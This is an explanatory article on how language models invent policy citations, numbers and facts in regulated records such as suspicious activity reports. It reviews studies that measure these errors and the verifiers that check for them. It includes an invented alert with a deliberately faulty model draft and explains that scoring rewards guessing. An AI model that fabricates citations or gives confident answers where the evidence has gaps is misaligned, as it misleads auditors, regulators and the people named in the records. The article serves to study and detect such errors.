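# Invented policy citations and wrong numbers in AI-written compliance records: how they arise and how they are measured

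## What can go wrong when a language model writes a regulated record?

A regulated record is a document that an organisation must be able to justify to an auditor, a court or a regulator. Examples include an insurer's reasons for refusing a claim and a law firm's court filing. In banking, the standard example is the suspicious activity report (SAR), in which a US bank tells the government that it suspects a customer of money laundering or another crime. Bank investigators have traditionally written SARs by hand from transaction lists and customer files. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) describes that work as slow and inconsistent. It also describes newer systems in which a language model drafts the explanation and a person reviews it before the bank submits the report.

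Brokerage firms use generative AI similarly, most often to condense long documents and extract names, relationships and other key facts from them, according to the *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the body that supervises US brokers. These tasks make up much of the work of drafting a record.

### From documents to draft

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next in a passage. It writes by predicting a word or part of a word, adding it to the text, and repeating the process. Its training text does not usually include a bank's customer files or internal policies, so developers have to supply them. Retrieval is the step that finds the relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it writes.

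*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes one such design for anti-money-laundering (AML) alerts, the automatic warnings that a bank's monitoring software raises about an account. The search first filters documents by customer, date range, type of rule and access rights. It then ranks the rest by relevance to the alert, drops near-duplicates and gives priority to the policy version in force. For each case, the model receives the resulting documents and data as an evidence bundle, in which every item has its own identifier.

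The draft usually has to fit a fixed template so that other software can file it. A structured output is an answer divided into named fields, some of which accept only values from a list. Torres and colleagues require a decision (dismiss, monitor or escalate), a confidence level, a short rationale with citations, the identifiers of supporting evidence, the identifiers of contradicting or missing evidence, and recommended next steps. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs*, a feature for software developers, guarantees that an answer will match such a template, including every required field and using only allowed values. The guarantee covers only the answer's form, so a field for the total of a customer's deposits can still contain the wrong number.

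Torres and colleagues therefore add a verifier, a program that compares the draft with the bundle. If the draft cites an identifier that does not exist or gives a total that conflicts with the transaction data, the verifier sends it back to the model with a description of the error, and the model rewrites it.

### Why a fluent error does more damage in a record

Researchers call model output a hallucination when it reads well but is false or unsupported. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) observe that these errors were easier to spot in early language models, which often produced plain nonsense. Modern models write false sentences as smoothly as true ones, so a reviewer who checks only whether the text makes sense will tend to miss the errors.

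A mistake like that in a chat may waste a few minutes of the user's time, but in a suspicious activity report (SAR) it can matter for years. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC) manual for US bank examiners calls the SAR's narrative section "critical" because it is the only place on the form where the bank can explain the suspicion in free text. The manual adds that incorrect or disorganised narratives can make further analysis difficult or impossible. Under *Suspicious Activity Report Supporting Documentation* (2007), guidance from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bank must keep the report and its supporting documents for five years and hand them over when FinCEN, law enforcement or a supervisor asks. An investigator can therefore check the narrative against the bank statements years later.

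Using a model also does not shift the responsibility. FINRA tells its members that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, and it lists misrepresented rules or policies and inaccurate client data among the risks to manage. Torres and colleagues go further, writing that a single fabricated policy reference can invalidate an entire record. They cite no ruling or regulation for this, so it is probably best read as a warning about how an auditor might react.

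Language models make unsupported statements partly because of how developers train and score them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares the model to a student facing a hard exam. Most tests of language models give credit for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". A guess with a one in five chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so tuning a model to do well on such tests produces a model that guesses. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this explanation alongside a more pessimistic result from Xu and colleagues (2024), a proof that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. That proof gives no error rate for any particular task, and the same review points to evidence that models carry usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. This gives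 some reason to think that a model could flag a gap in the evidence if its instructions and template allowed it.

### Errors against the documents, errors against the world

Alansari and Luqman separate output that contradicts its source from output that adds something the source does not contain. They also distinguish faithfulness errors, where the text departs from the supplied material or instructions, from factuality errors, where it departs from real-world facts. The second distinction matters for regulated records because a sentence can be faithful to its source but factually wrong, or the reverse.

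A draft may name a customer's business partner when no document in the bundle mentions one. Even if the partner exists and the name appeared in the model's training text, the bank cannot show where the statement came from, so in a regulated record it counts as an error. A draft can also match a source that is itself wrong, as when it accurately copies the customer's occupation from a file that is years out of date. Nie and colleagues describe outdated details as a common weakness of older bank systems, which collected occupation and similar information when the account opened and rarely updated it.

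Statements about rules need to be checked against both the bundle and an outside source. The bundle can include the bank's own policies, but someone has to check the law behind those policies against an official text.

### An invented bank alert

The following alert, bank, customer and policies are invented, but the legal background is real. US banks must file a currency transaction report when one person's cash deposits, or cash withdrawals, total more than $10,000 in one business day. Some customers split their cash transactions to stay below that threshold, which the law calls structuring. FinCEN (2025), in answers to common questions issued jointly with the federal banking regulators, defines structuring as conducting cash transactions in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, to evade the report. FinCEN's *Notice to Customers* gives the example of Jane, who needs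 $18,000 in cash for woodcarving supplies and cashes a $9,000 cheque on Monday and another on Tuesday to avoid the report. This is a crime even if the money came from a legal source.

Whether cash deposits count as structuring depends on the customer's purpose, which bank statements do not show. Under FFIEC's *Appendix G*, examiners should not assume that a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on a Monday and again on the Wednesday is structuring. The bank should first look at the account history and other customer information. FinCEN likewise states that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves oblige a bank to file a SAR. A bank must file when the activity involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer designed it to evade the reporting rules.

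The $10,000 figure may change. A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *STREAMLINE Act*, would raise it to $30,000, and PYMNTS reported in September that the Treasury was also considering higher thresholds (*Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026). If the figure changes, a model that learned the old one in training could keep producing it.

The evidence bundle for the invented alert holds ten items.

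| Identifier | Item | Content |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Cash deposit | $9,500 on 3 March 2026 |
| T2 | Cash deposit | $9,200 on 5 March 2026 |
| T3 | Cash deposit | $9,800 on 6 March 2026 |
| T4 | Cash deposit | $9,400 on 10 March 2026 |
| T5 | Cash deposit | $9,600 on 12 March 2026 |
| T6 | Outgoing wire transfer | $45,000 on 13 March 2026; no recipient given |
| P1 | Policy TM-4, version 3 (in force since 1 January 2026) | Review three or more cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within 14 days |
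| P2 | Policy TM-4, version 2 (superseded) | Required four or more such deposits within 7 days |
| K1 | Customer profile | Occupation: restaurant owner |
| K2 | Account note, 20 January 2026 | Records the sale of the restaurant |

The deposits add up to $47,500. No single day's cash passes $10,000, so the bank owes no currency transaction report. All five deposits fall within ten calendar days, which meets version 3 of the policy comfortably. Version 2 is another matter. If the bank counts both the first and the last day, no seven-day stretch contains more than three deposits, and a draft that relied on the old version would quote a real rule correctly and close the alert. (If the bank counts elapsed days instead, 3 to 10 March is seven days and contains four deposits. A policy has to specify which method applies.)

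### Marking the faulty draft

Suppose the model returns this: "The restaurant owner's five deposits total $54,700 and followed a $45,000 wire to his brother. Policy TM-9 requires a report." The number of deposits and the amount of the wire are right. Most of the rest is wrong, and the errors are of four kinds. Torres and colleagues give definitions for three and a stress test for the fourth, which they turn into formal error rates.

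A numerical inconsistency is an amount, total, threshold, date or order of events that disagrees with the evidence. The draft has two. It gives the total as $54,700 instead of $47,500, which reorders the digits and overstates the total by $7,200. The wrong figure looks plausible, and a reviewer would have to add up T1 to T5 to catch it. The draft also uses the word "followed" to place the deposits after the wire, but the wire left the account the day after the last deposit. This second error may well be more harmful. FFIEC's examples of what a SAR narrative should describe include cash that arrives in amounts just under the reporting threshold and then leaves in one transfer. If the wire came first, the deposits could be a customer adding money to an empty account.

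The sentence about the brother is an unsupported assertion, meaning one that introduces a person, organisation or fact found in none of the cited evidence. T6 gives an amount and a date but no recipient. That gap could easily lead a model to invent one, because FFIEC expects a narrative about structured deposits and outgoing transfers to include the beneficiaries of those transfers. The definition counts only cited evidence, so even a true fact from an uncited item would be unsupported, and this draft cites no items. The brother appears nowhere in the bundle, so the sentence would also fail a looser test that compared it with all the evidence.

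A policy hallucination is a statement that cites a policy or rule that does not exist, or attributes to a real one something it does not contain. "Policy TM-9 requires a report" is an example. The bank has no TM-9, and changing the number to TM-4 would still leave the sentence wrong, because TM-4 requires a review, which may end without a report. A program that only looked up policy numbers would accept "TM-4 requires a report." The federal rules do not require a report either, since nothing in the draft gives a reason to suspect that the customer meant to evade the reporting rules.

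The remaining error, "restaurant owner", is the hardest to see. K1 supports the phrase word for word, so a sentence-by-sentence check against that item would find nothing wrong, but the draft ignores K2. This is a failure to state uncertainty, which means giving a definite answer where the evidence is missing, insufficient or conflicting. Only a reader who considers the whole bundle can detect it. The phrase also matters to the decision because restaurants take in a lot of cash, which would offer an innocent explanation for the deposits. That explanation is much weaker after a sale in January. The buyer might have paid in cash, in which case the sale itself could explain the deposits, but the documents do not establish where the money came from.

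An uncertainty field is a named slot in the structured output where the model can state that evidence is missing, insufficient or conflicting. Torres and colleagues call theirs "unknowns". Official forms have had a simple version for years. FinCEN (2019) requires banks to either fill in each critical item on its currency transaction report or tick a box marked "Unknown". For the recipient of the wire, the model should abstain, which means declining to give a value because the evidence does not settle it. For the occupation, it should report the conflict and name both documents.

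A version that the bundle supports might read: "Five cash deposits between 3 and 12 March 2026 total $47,500 (T1 to T5). A $45,000 wire left the account on 13 March; the evidence does not identify the recipient (T6). The customer profile lists the occupation as restaurant owner (K1), but a note of 20 January records the sale of the restaurant (K2). The deposits meet the criteria for review in policy TM-4, version 3 (P1)." An investigator who reads this knows to find out who received the wire and where the cash came from.

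## How has one study measured all of these failures together?

In April 2026 Torres and colleagues published an experiment that scored citations, numbers and policy claims in the same AI-written records. The task was alert triage, in which a bank decides whether to dismiss an alert, keep monitoring the account or escalate the case to an investigator. The experiment compared three language-model systems. The simplest gave the model only a summary of the alert and some of the customer's transactions. The second added retrieval, and the full system also ran counterfactual checks, which change a fact in the case and test whether the decision and its explanation change accordingly.

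### The alerts and the evidence

Real bank alerts are confidential, so Torres and colleagues used synthetic ones. Their main dataset is SynthAML, which Jensen, Ferwerda and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A synthetic data set to benchmark anti-money laundering methods*. Torres and colleagues call it SynthAML10, but the "10" seems to be a reference number copied from the 2023 article. Jensen and colleagues fitted a statistical model to alerts from the Danish bank Spar Nord and used it to generate 20,000 artificial alerts with more than 16 million transactions.

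SynthAML contains far less than a bank's case file. Each alert has a date and an outcome (reported to the authorities or dismissed), and each transaction has a time, a direction, a type such as cash or wire, and a size. SynthAML has no customer profiles, policies or counterparties (the people or firms on the other side of a payment). Jensen and colleagues took logarithms of the transaction sizes, added noise and rescaled the results, so the sizes are not in kroner and a cash transaction can have a size of 5.70. Nobody can calculate a total in kroner from these sizes without constants that the bank keeps secret. The labels could also mislead a model, because "credit" in SynthAML means money leaving the account, the opposite of its usual meaning on a bank statement.

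Torres and colleagues nevertheless score amounts, counterparties and customer risk ratings, so that material must have come from somewhere else. They wrote a collection of short policy documents themselves. They also generated case summaries from SynthAML and give "top counterparties" as an example of what the summaries contain, although SynthAML has no counterparties. The counterparties could have come from their other source, AMLSim, which Suzumura and Kanezashi (2021) describe in *Anti-Money Laundering Datasets* as a simulator of bank transactions. Its output files cover accounts, individuals and organisations. Torres and colleagues report one set of results and do not say which dataset produced it.

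The triage results make it even harder to tell. One of Torres and colleagues' comparison systems, a conventional classifier with no language model, caught 66% of the suspicious alerts, and 42% of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. About 17% of SynthAML alerts ended in a report. If the same share of alerts in the triage test were suspicious, the classifier would have wrongly escalated about 19% of the harmless ones. Together, the 66% and 19% rates normally imply about a 74% chance of ranking a random suspicious alert above a random harmless one. The best model that Jensen and colleagues tested on SynthAML reached 64%, where guessing gives 50%. Torres and colleagues may have had richer inputs or different alerts, but their description doesn't give enough detail to check.

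### Drafting, checking and repairing a record

For each alert, the search step fills the evidence bundle with a set number of policies, customer records, transactions and similar past cases. The model then completes the template and must cite at least one item in each paragraph of its rationale.

The verifier checks identifiers, totals, dates, thresholds and the order of events. Each error goes back to the model for repair with a specific message, such as "your total amount conflicts with evidence e_T3". Torres and colleagues advise banks to allow only a few rounds of repair because each round takes time and money. They do not give the limit they used.

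The counterfactual checks come last. The model proposes small changes to the case that should reverse its decision, and a separate program tests whether they do. For the invented bank alert, one such change would keep only two of the five cash deposits, too few to require a review under version 3 of policy TM-4. The model then runs again on the altered case, and the system accepts the change only if the new rationale fits the altered facts. The finished record lists the accepted changes so an investigator can see what would have led to a different recommendation.

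Text of this kind can introduce its own errors. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes another anti-money-laundering system that drafts parts of suspicious activity reports from counterfactuals. Some counterfactuals name specific transactions and others name only an overall indicator, but the developers used one sentence template for both. When a counterfactual named only an indicator, the template produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", which presents transaction evidence that does not exist. The developers have since written separate wording for each type.

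### What each rate counts

Torres and colleagues define five measures of the written record.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Citation validity | Share of cited identifiers that exist in the evidence bundle |
| Evidence support rate | Share of sentences in the rationale whose cited evidence contains the entities and numbers they mention, such as amounts, times, counterparties and risk ratings |
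| Numerical inconsistency rate | Incorrect amounts, totals, thresholds or time order, relative to the evidence |
| Policy hallucination rate | Claims that cite a policy but cannot be found in the policy collection |
| Unsupported assertion rate | Sentences that introduce entities or facts found in none of the cited evidence |

Suppose the faulty draft about the restaurant owner had cited T1 to T6 and K1 for its first sentence, and a nonexistent item, P9, for its second. Seven of the eight identifiers exist, so citation validity would be high, at 0.88, even though the draft gets most things wrong. The evidence support rate would be zero, because K1 and the transactions contain neither the $54,700 total nor any mention of a brother, and P9 does not exist.

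A correct draft can also lose points. The bundle lists the five deposits separately, so the true total of $47,500 does not appear in any document. A program that only looked for matching numbers would mark the sentence giving that total as unsupported. Torres and colleagues do not explain whether their scoring method can add the deposits together.

*VERITYGATE* (Gupta, 2026) reports a similar problem with a program that checks AI-written explanations of credit card recommendations. For each claim, the model declares identifiers, names and numbers, which the program compares with lists of allowed values. The program rejected 2400.0 because its list contained 2400.00, although all three human raters accepted the figure. Gupta therefore warns against treating the program's rejection rates as hallucination rates.

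### The results

The published figures for the three language-model systems are as follows. Higher is better for the first two measures and the last.

| Measure | Model only | With retrieval | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citation validity | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Evidence support rate | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Numerical inconsistency rate | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Policy hallucination rate | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
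| Appropriate response when a cited item is removed | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Most of the improvement in the first four measures came with retrieval. Citation validity rose by 36 percentage points overall, 34 of them from retrieval. Triage decisions also improved. Of the alerts each version escalated, 31% were suspicious for the model alone, 49% with retrieval and 53% for the full system.

However, the model-only system is a weak baseline because it received no policy documents. Its template still required citations, so it could only guess at them. Models seem to invent identifiers much less often when they are given the available ones. Gupta gave three models the full evidence for 150 explanations each and, before any repair, counted six nonexistent identifiers from the small model GPT-4o mini and one from Claude Sonnet 4.6. For a bank that already supplies its documents, the 0.96 in the retrieval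 column is probably a more useful baseline.

It is also unclear which model the figures describe. Torres and colleagues mention a high-capacity general-purpose model and a smaller, cheaper one, but name neither and publish only one row per system. They give no counts or margins of error. If the rates are per record and the test covered 100 records, the fall in policy hallucination from 0.05 to 0.02 would be a difference of three records.

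### The measures without results

Torres and colleagues define the unsupported assertion rate, which is meant to catch the invented brother, but publish no figure for it. The evidence support rate would also catch the sentence about the brother. However, it falls when a sentence contains a wrong number or cites the wrong item too, so readers cannot tell from it how often the model invented a person.

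The study also describes a test in which the bundle contains mildly conflicting or incomplete information. The model should report the problem in the "unknowns" field instead of making up the missing fact. The study reports no result for this test either, so it provides no evidence on whether the field works.

The design of the template adds to the uncertainty. The fields used in the experiment include one for the identifiers of contradicting or missing evidence, but no separate one for "unknowns". A missing document has no identifier in the bundle, and if the model made one up, the verifier should reject it. If the field accepts only identifiers, the model has no obvious way to record that the recipient of a wire is unknown.

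### A verifier that checks what the study scores

The verifier looks for nonexistent identifiers and wrong numbers, and two of the published measures count the same errors. A high score on these measures mostly confirms that the repair loop fixed what the verifier found, and provides less evidence about errors the verifier cannot detect.

Repair may even hide an error instead of fixing it. If a model is told that TM-9 does not exist, it could substitute TM-4 and cite P1. The identifier would then be valid, but the sentence would still misstate the policy. Gupta's results suggest that errors of this sort are more likely to survive repair than simple ones. After one round of repair, 841 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's claims still failed. All of them cited the wrong type of evidence, and only one also had a number error.

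Torres and colleagues write that they applied the verifier to all the systems that use a language model, and that it rejects drafts with nonexistent citations. This is hard to reconcile with the model-only result, where 38% of the cited identifiers did not exist. They may have scored the drafts before repair, kept the last draft when repeated repairs failed, or not run the verifier on this system at all. The explanation matters for the other columns too, because a score taken after repair reflects the verifier as well as the model.

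Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, show one way to avoid much of this overlap. Their program checks answers to numerical questions about company accounts. It takes the figures from the company's official filing and determines the formula without using the model's answer. They score the program's decisions against reference answers that it cannot access. Across six models and three sets of questions, the program accepted no answer known to be wrong, but it rejected some correct ones, including one for the 2025 financial year that it had compared with figures for 2026. Torres and colleagues do not report how many correct drafts their verifier sent back.

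### How much of the gain comes from repair?

Torres and colleagues credit the full system's lower error rates to the counterfactual checks and the repair loop together, but their design cannot separate the effects of the two. If the verifier also ran on the retrieval system, as their description implies, repair cannot explain the difference in error rates unless it worked differently in the full system. If the verifier ran only on the full system, either addition or both could explain the difference. Separating their effects would require testing four versions of the retrieval system: with neither addition, with repair only, with counterfactual checks only, and with both.

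It would also need a control for extra attempts, since a model that rewrites a record may fix an error by chance. Hall and colleagues compared a general request to try again with a message identifying the conflict. On their own set of questions, the general request led Qwen3-30B to a correct, verified answer in 6.5% of cases, and the first specific message did so in 46.3%. The two figures come from different subsets of errors, so Hall and colleagues present them only as descriptive. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that specific feedback is worthwhile.

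Gupta's experiment isolates the effect of repair more cleanly by running the same cases with and without it. One round of repair raised the share of claims that passed the checker from 19.7% to 28.0% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 52.1% to 54.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The average number of passing claims per Sonnet explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67, so the reader received slightly less verified information despite the higher pass rate. A second round brought no clear further gain.

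An error rate can also fall because the system deletes text. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three ways of repairing 916 answers that a detector had flagged: deleting unsupported claims, replacing them with text from the source, and having a model rewrite them. Language models then graded the results. Deletion most reduced the share of answers marked as containing unsupported content, but it kept only 64.3% of the text. Rewriting kept 80.1% and reduced that share least. In one answer, the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison" had an unsupported date and a supported prison term, and deletion removed both.

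The verifier that Torres and colleagues used also flagged too many claims. Where they could match its decisions with human annotations, only about 40% of the claims it flagged overlapped with a marked error. The system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had considered clean. The results table doesn't report the length of the rationales or the number of claims in them, so the full system may have made fewer errors partly by writing less. A shorter record could be worse for a bank if it left out the sentence about the wire.

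### Removing a cited item

A model can cite a relevant document that played no part in its decision. To detect this, Torres and colleagues remove an important cited item from the bundle and run the model again. The model should stop citing the item and adjust its rationale or decision in the expected direction. The full system scored 0.76 on this test, compared with 0.57 for retrieval alone.

The verifier may account for part of that score, because it should reject any draft that cites an item no longer in the bundle. Whether the reasoning changes is more informative, and the right change depends on which item was removed. If T2 is removed from the invented alert, the total should fall to $38,300, but the draft should still conclude that a review is required, because the remaining four deposits require one under TM-4. Scoring such cases requires a rule for which changes to expect. Torres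 and colleagues refer readers to a section 4.7 for the counterfactual protocol, but their section 4 ends at 4.6.

The test also needs a comparison with an unedited bundle, because a model's output can vary between runs for unrelated reasons. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) show how much this can matter. They copied four words from a sentence in a model's answer into a passage the model had not cited for that sentence, then asked the same question again. In their main test, on one set of questions, the model moved its citation to the altered passage for 52 of 371 sentences, or 14%. None of those citations would have pointed there without the added words.

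In another version of their experiment, Khan and Bhuyan added words to passages that the model already cited for a different sentence. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 58 of 69 cases, but it cited the passage in all 69 without the added words, so the much higher figure came from how they had selected the passages. Torres and colleagues define a stability test, which makes irrelevant changes such as reordering equivalent transactions and checks that the decision stays the same. This test would provide part of the missing comparison, but their results table has no figure for it.

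### The limits that Torres and colleagues state

Torres and colleagues accept that synthetic data may miss changes in customer behaviour, poor data quality and the rules of individual banks, and that their gains may not carry over to real alerts. The public datasets also lack a bank's three possible decisions, so they used what they call an approximation. They treated suspicious alerts as "escalate" and clearly normal ones as "dismiss", and used a score range or preset threshold to assign borderline cases to "monitor".

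The researchers call their evidence support measures imperfect proxies for auditability and would prefer to have experienced investigators review the rationales. They also caution that a mathematically minimal change to a case can be unrealistic in practice, and that a successful counterfactual does not prove a decision correct. They recommend that, before relying on such a system, a bank test it on its own past alerts under strict privacy controls and then introduce it with human approval. Their experiment covers only triage, and they leave the drafting of suspicious activity reports to future work.

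## How can a citation to a rule be checked?

Torres and colleagues' policy hallucination rate counts both invented and misread policies, but a checker has to look for them in different ways. The table below splits the task into five questions, in the order a checker would normally ask them, and applies them to two sentences about the invented bank alert. Here, "instrument" means a whole law, regulation or policy.

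| Question | "Policy TM-9 requires a report" | "Policy TM-4 requires a report" |
|---|---|---|
| Does the instrument exist? | No | Yes |
| Does the cited article or section exist? | Not reached | The sentence names none |
| Was it in force? | Not reached | Version 3 was, but the sentence names no version |
| Does the passage support the sentence? | Not reached | No, TM-4 requires a review |
| Does the draft cite the other rules it depends on? | Not reached | No, the duty to report comes from federal rules |

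TM-9 fails at the first question, while the TM-4 sentence reaches the fourth. The evidence bundle contains no federal rules, so even a correct sentence about the duty to report would need an outside source.

### Finding the rule

A program must find a citation in the text before looking it up. It usually does this by pattern matching, which searches for strings of a certain shape, such as "TM-" followed by a number. *FinRegQA-EU* (Rakhmasari, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a pattern matcher for EU financial law that recognises the name or number of an instrument and any article, paragraph or point given with it. Pattern matching takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it works only if the writer names the rule in a form that the pattern covers.

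Bui and Tran Minh (2026), in *Vietnamese Legal Ontology*, traced 67,868 citations in answers published on a Vietnamese legal website, and 48,649 of them did not name a law. For 92% of those, a program identified the law by searching the surrounding text for its name. For example, one answer cited "Clause 3, Article 101 of this Code", and the program found "Labor Code 2019" 145 characters earlier.

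A number alone can also be ambiguous or misleading. In Vietnam, 72 local authorities have each issued a decision numbered 01/2024/QD-UBND. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives a US example, "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348". The case at volume 995, page 348 of that series of law reports is actually *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* A lookup should therefore check that the name and number belong together.

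The next step is to find the article, but a checker must first settle which version of the law applies, because amendments can renumber articles. Bui and Tran Minh matched 61,487 citations to a dated version. Of these, 5,683 gave an article that the version did not contain, and the program could not check another 4,110 because it had no article-by-article text for the law. The remaining 51,694 led to an actual provision.

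A list of replacements can show whether a rule was in force, provided the list is complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked language models to check answers that cited replaced internet standards. In 24 cases, the researchers had deleted the replacement from the list. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors from the documents' titles, dates and abstracts alone, but only one when it also received the incomplete list.

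### When the lookup finds nothing

If a search for a rule returns nothing, the rule may be invented or the database may have a gap. A bank should have a complete register of its own policies, so TM-9's absence from it is strong evidence that the policy was invented. Public sources of law are less complete. Liu and colleagues attribute some of their checking system's failures to poor access to legal citations and page numbers, which puts people without subscriptions to commercial databases at a disadvantage.

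Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, label each citation existing, unresolved or fabricated. They studied academic references, but the method would also suit citations to rules. Their program searches two scholarly databases and scores the closest match from 0 to 1. The title contributes 60% of the score, the authors 20%, the year 15% and the journal or conference 5%. A score of at least 0.85 means "existing", and a score below 0.60, or no match, means "fabricated". Anything in between is "unresolved". A reference with a real title, year and journal but entirely wrong authors would score 0.80, so the program would label it unresolved.

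How unresolved references are counted can greatly change the reported fabrication rate. In the study's basic test, the program labelled 38.1% of Claude Sonnet's references as existing, 15.7% as fabricated and 46.2% as unresolved. Even if every "existing" and "fabricated" label is right, the true share of fabricated references could be anywhere from 15.7% to 61.9%. Zhao and colleagues manually checked 35 unresolved references from across the study and found that 16 were fabricated and four existed, but could not settle the other 15. If the same proportions held for Claude Sonnet's unresolved references, its fabrication rate would be about 37%, more than double the 15.7% labelled as fabricated. A sample of 35 is too small for a precise estimate, but it suggests that unresolved references should not be assumed to exist.

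The Vietnamese figures have a similar spread. In 8.4% of citations, the cited article is missing from the matched version of the law. Including every citation that the program could not trace to a provision raises the figure to 23.8%. The program was at fault for some of these additional failures, including one where it had received the law's name with a typo and a stray word.

### Does the passage support the sentence?

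Bui and Tran Minh treat a citation as confirmed if at least half of the provision's five-word sequences also appear in the answer. This simple test confirms only 19,012 citations, or 28% of the total. Many of the others may be good, because an answer can paraphrase a clause correctly without repeating its wording.

The test can also pass a false sentence. The text of TM-4 is "Review three or more cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within 14 days". Suppose a draft cites TM-4 as requiring a report for "three or more cash deposits of $8,000 to $10,000 within 14 days". The draft repeats eight of the policy's nine five-word sequences, so it would pass easily even though it replaces the duty to review with a duty to report.

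A language model can check a citation by comparing the meanings of the claim and its source instead of their words. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on citations to US court cases. Each received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page or case, and had to decide whether the source supported the claim. Verma created errors by substituting a different case or changing only the page number.

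The models caught 93% to 100% of the substitutions when the new case came from an unrelated document. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in legal briefs. They tended to accept a page that discussed the right topic even if it did not support the specific claim. The TM-4 sentence has this kind of error, since it cites a policy that is about suspicious deposits but does not contain the duty in question.

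Verma's results may not apply exactly to policies, because the test excluded statutes and regulations. Some of the missed errors may have been harmless, since a neighbouring page can support the same claim. Legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs, but they reviewed only 23 citations from each set.

Stricter checking also produces more false alarms. GPT-4o caught the largest share of wrong page numbers in citations to court opinions, 60.6%, but it also rejected 34.9% of the valid citations. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% of the wrong page numbers and rejected only 4.1% of the valid citations. When Verma told the models to check that the cited page itself supported the claim, they caught more errors but also rejected more valid citations.

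Liu and colleagues gave models search tools and asked them to find errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors overall, including 95.2% of altered quotations and 83.2% of misrepresented cases, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Based on its overall scores, only about 41% of the citations it flagged were planted errors, so a person would have to review many false alarms. Outside this test, the system also found several real citation errors in briefs submitted to state supreme courts before language models came into use.

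### Comparing citations with an official answer

If a regulator has published its own answer to a question, a program can compare the citations in an AI's answer with those in the regulator's, without reading the rules. The European Banking Authority and the European Securities and Markets Authority publish many such answers, and Rakhmasari and colleagues use them as the reference for a measure called citation F1.

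The program extracts the citations from each answer. Precision is the share of the model's citations that also appear in the official answer. Recall is the share of the official answer's citations that the model included. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), so it is high only if both are high. A citation matches at the instrument level if it names the right law, and at the article level if it also names the right article.

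Suppose a model's answer cites Articles 92 and 178 of the Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR), the EU's main law on bank capital. It also cites Article 5 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers financial firms' computer systems. The official answer cites CRR Articles 178 and 180.

| Level | Model's citations | Official citations | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
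| Article | CRR 92, CRR 178, DORA 5 | CRR 178, CRR 180 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| Instrument | CRR, DORA | CRR | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Article 92 sets minimum capital ratios and Article 178 defines when a borrower is in default. An answer about how defaults affect a bank's capital could reasonably cite both. But the official answer doesn't include Article 92, so the program marks that citation wrong. Without it, the model's article-level score would be 0.50 instead of 0.40. Citing a nonexistent CRR Article 999 in its place would also give 0.40, so a correct extra citation and an invented one lower the score equally. The instrument-level score would stay at 0.67 in all three cases.

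A matching citation can also accompany a false statement. Rakhmasari and colleagues give an example about the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2). The official answer is that strong authentication of the payer applies to purchases covered by a credit line. One model cited the correct provision, Article 97(1)(b), but said it applies when a credit line does not cover the purchase. The citation would count as correct because the program never compares the sentence with the rule.

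### Rules that refer to other rules

An answer that cites one correct article may still be incomplete. Under Article 28 of South Korea's standards for spending public research funds, an institution that wants to change its budget for an international joint project needs prior approval under Article 73. A complete answer should cite both articles, each of which makes an exception if the amount changed only because of the exchange rate.

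*Citation-Closure Retrieval and Per-Rule Attribution for Real-World Regulatory Compliance Question Answering* (Ju and Lee, 2026) introduces RegOps-Bench, a test built around such links. It has 231 questions about 12 Korean documents, ranging from statutes to a practical manual. Of these, 56 come from a funding agency's list of common queries, and a language model wrote the other 175 based on them. A program maps the links between articles by recognising standard phrases such as "as prescribed by the Presidential Decree". Fixed rules then determine which articles each answer must cite. For example, answers to questions about exceptions to spending limits must cite the article on prior approval.

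Ju and Lee also developed RefWalk, a system that uses this map to answer the questions. A language model first identifies the question's topic and any conditions, such as the type of institution or the amount of money. RefWalk then retrieves 50 candidate articles and follows links from up to ten of them to related articles. It ranks the results three times, using the original question, the extracted topic and conditions, and both together, and keeps each article's best rank. Finally, the model writes each claim under the identifier of the rule it comes from, instead of listing citations at the end.

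Finding every necessary rule was difficult. RefWalk's top ten results included all the required articles for 45.9% of questions, compared with 39.0% for a standard search with reranking. RefWalk's rate was 89.6% for the simplest questions but only 10.5% for the hardest, which combine conditions with features such as links between documents or penalties. In one example that required five articles, the model cited only two.

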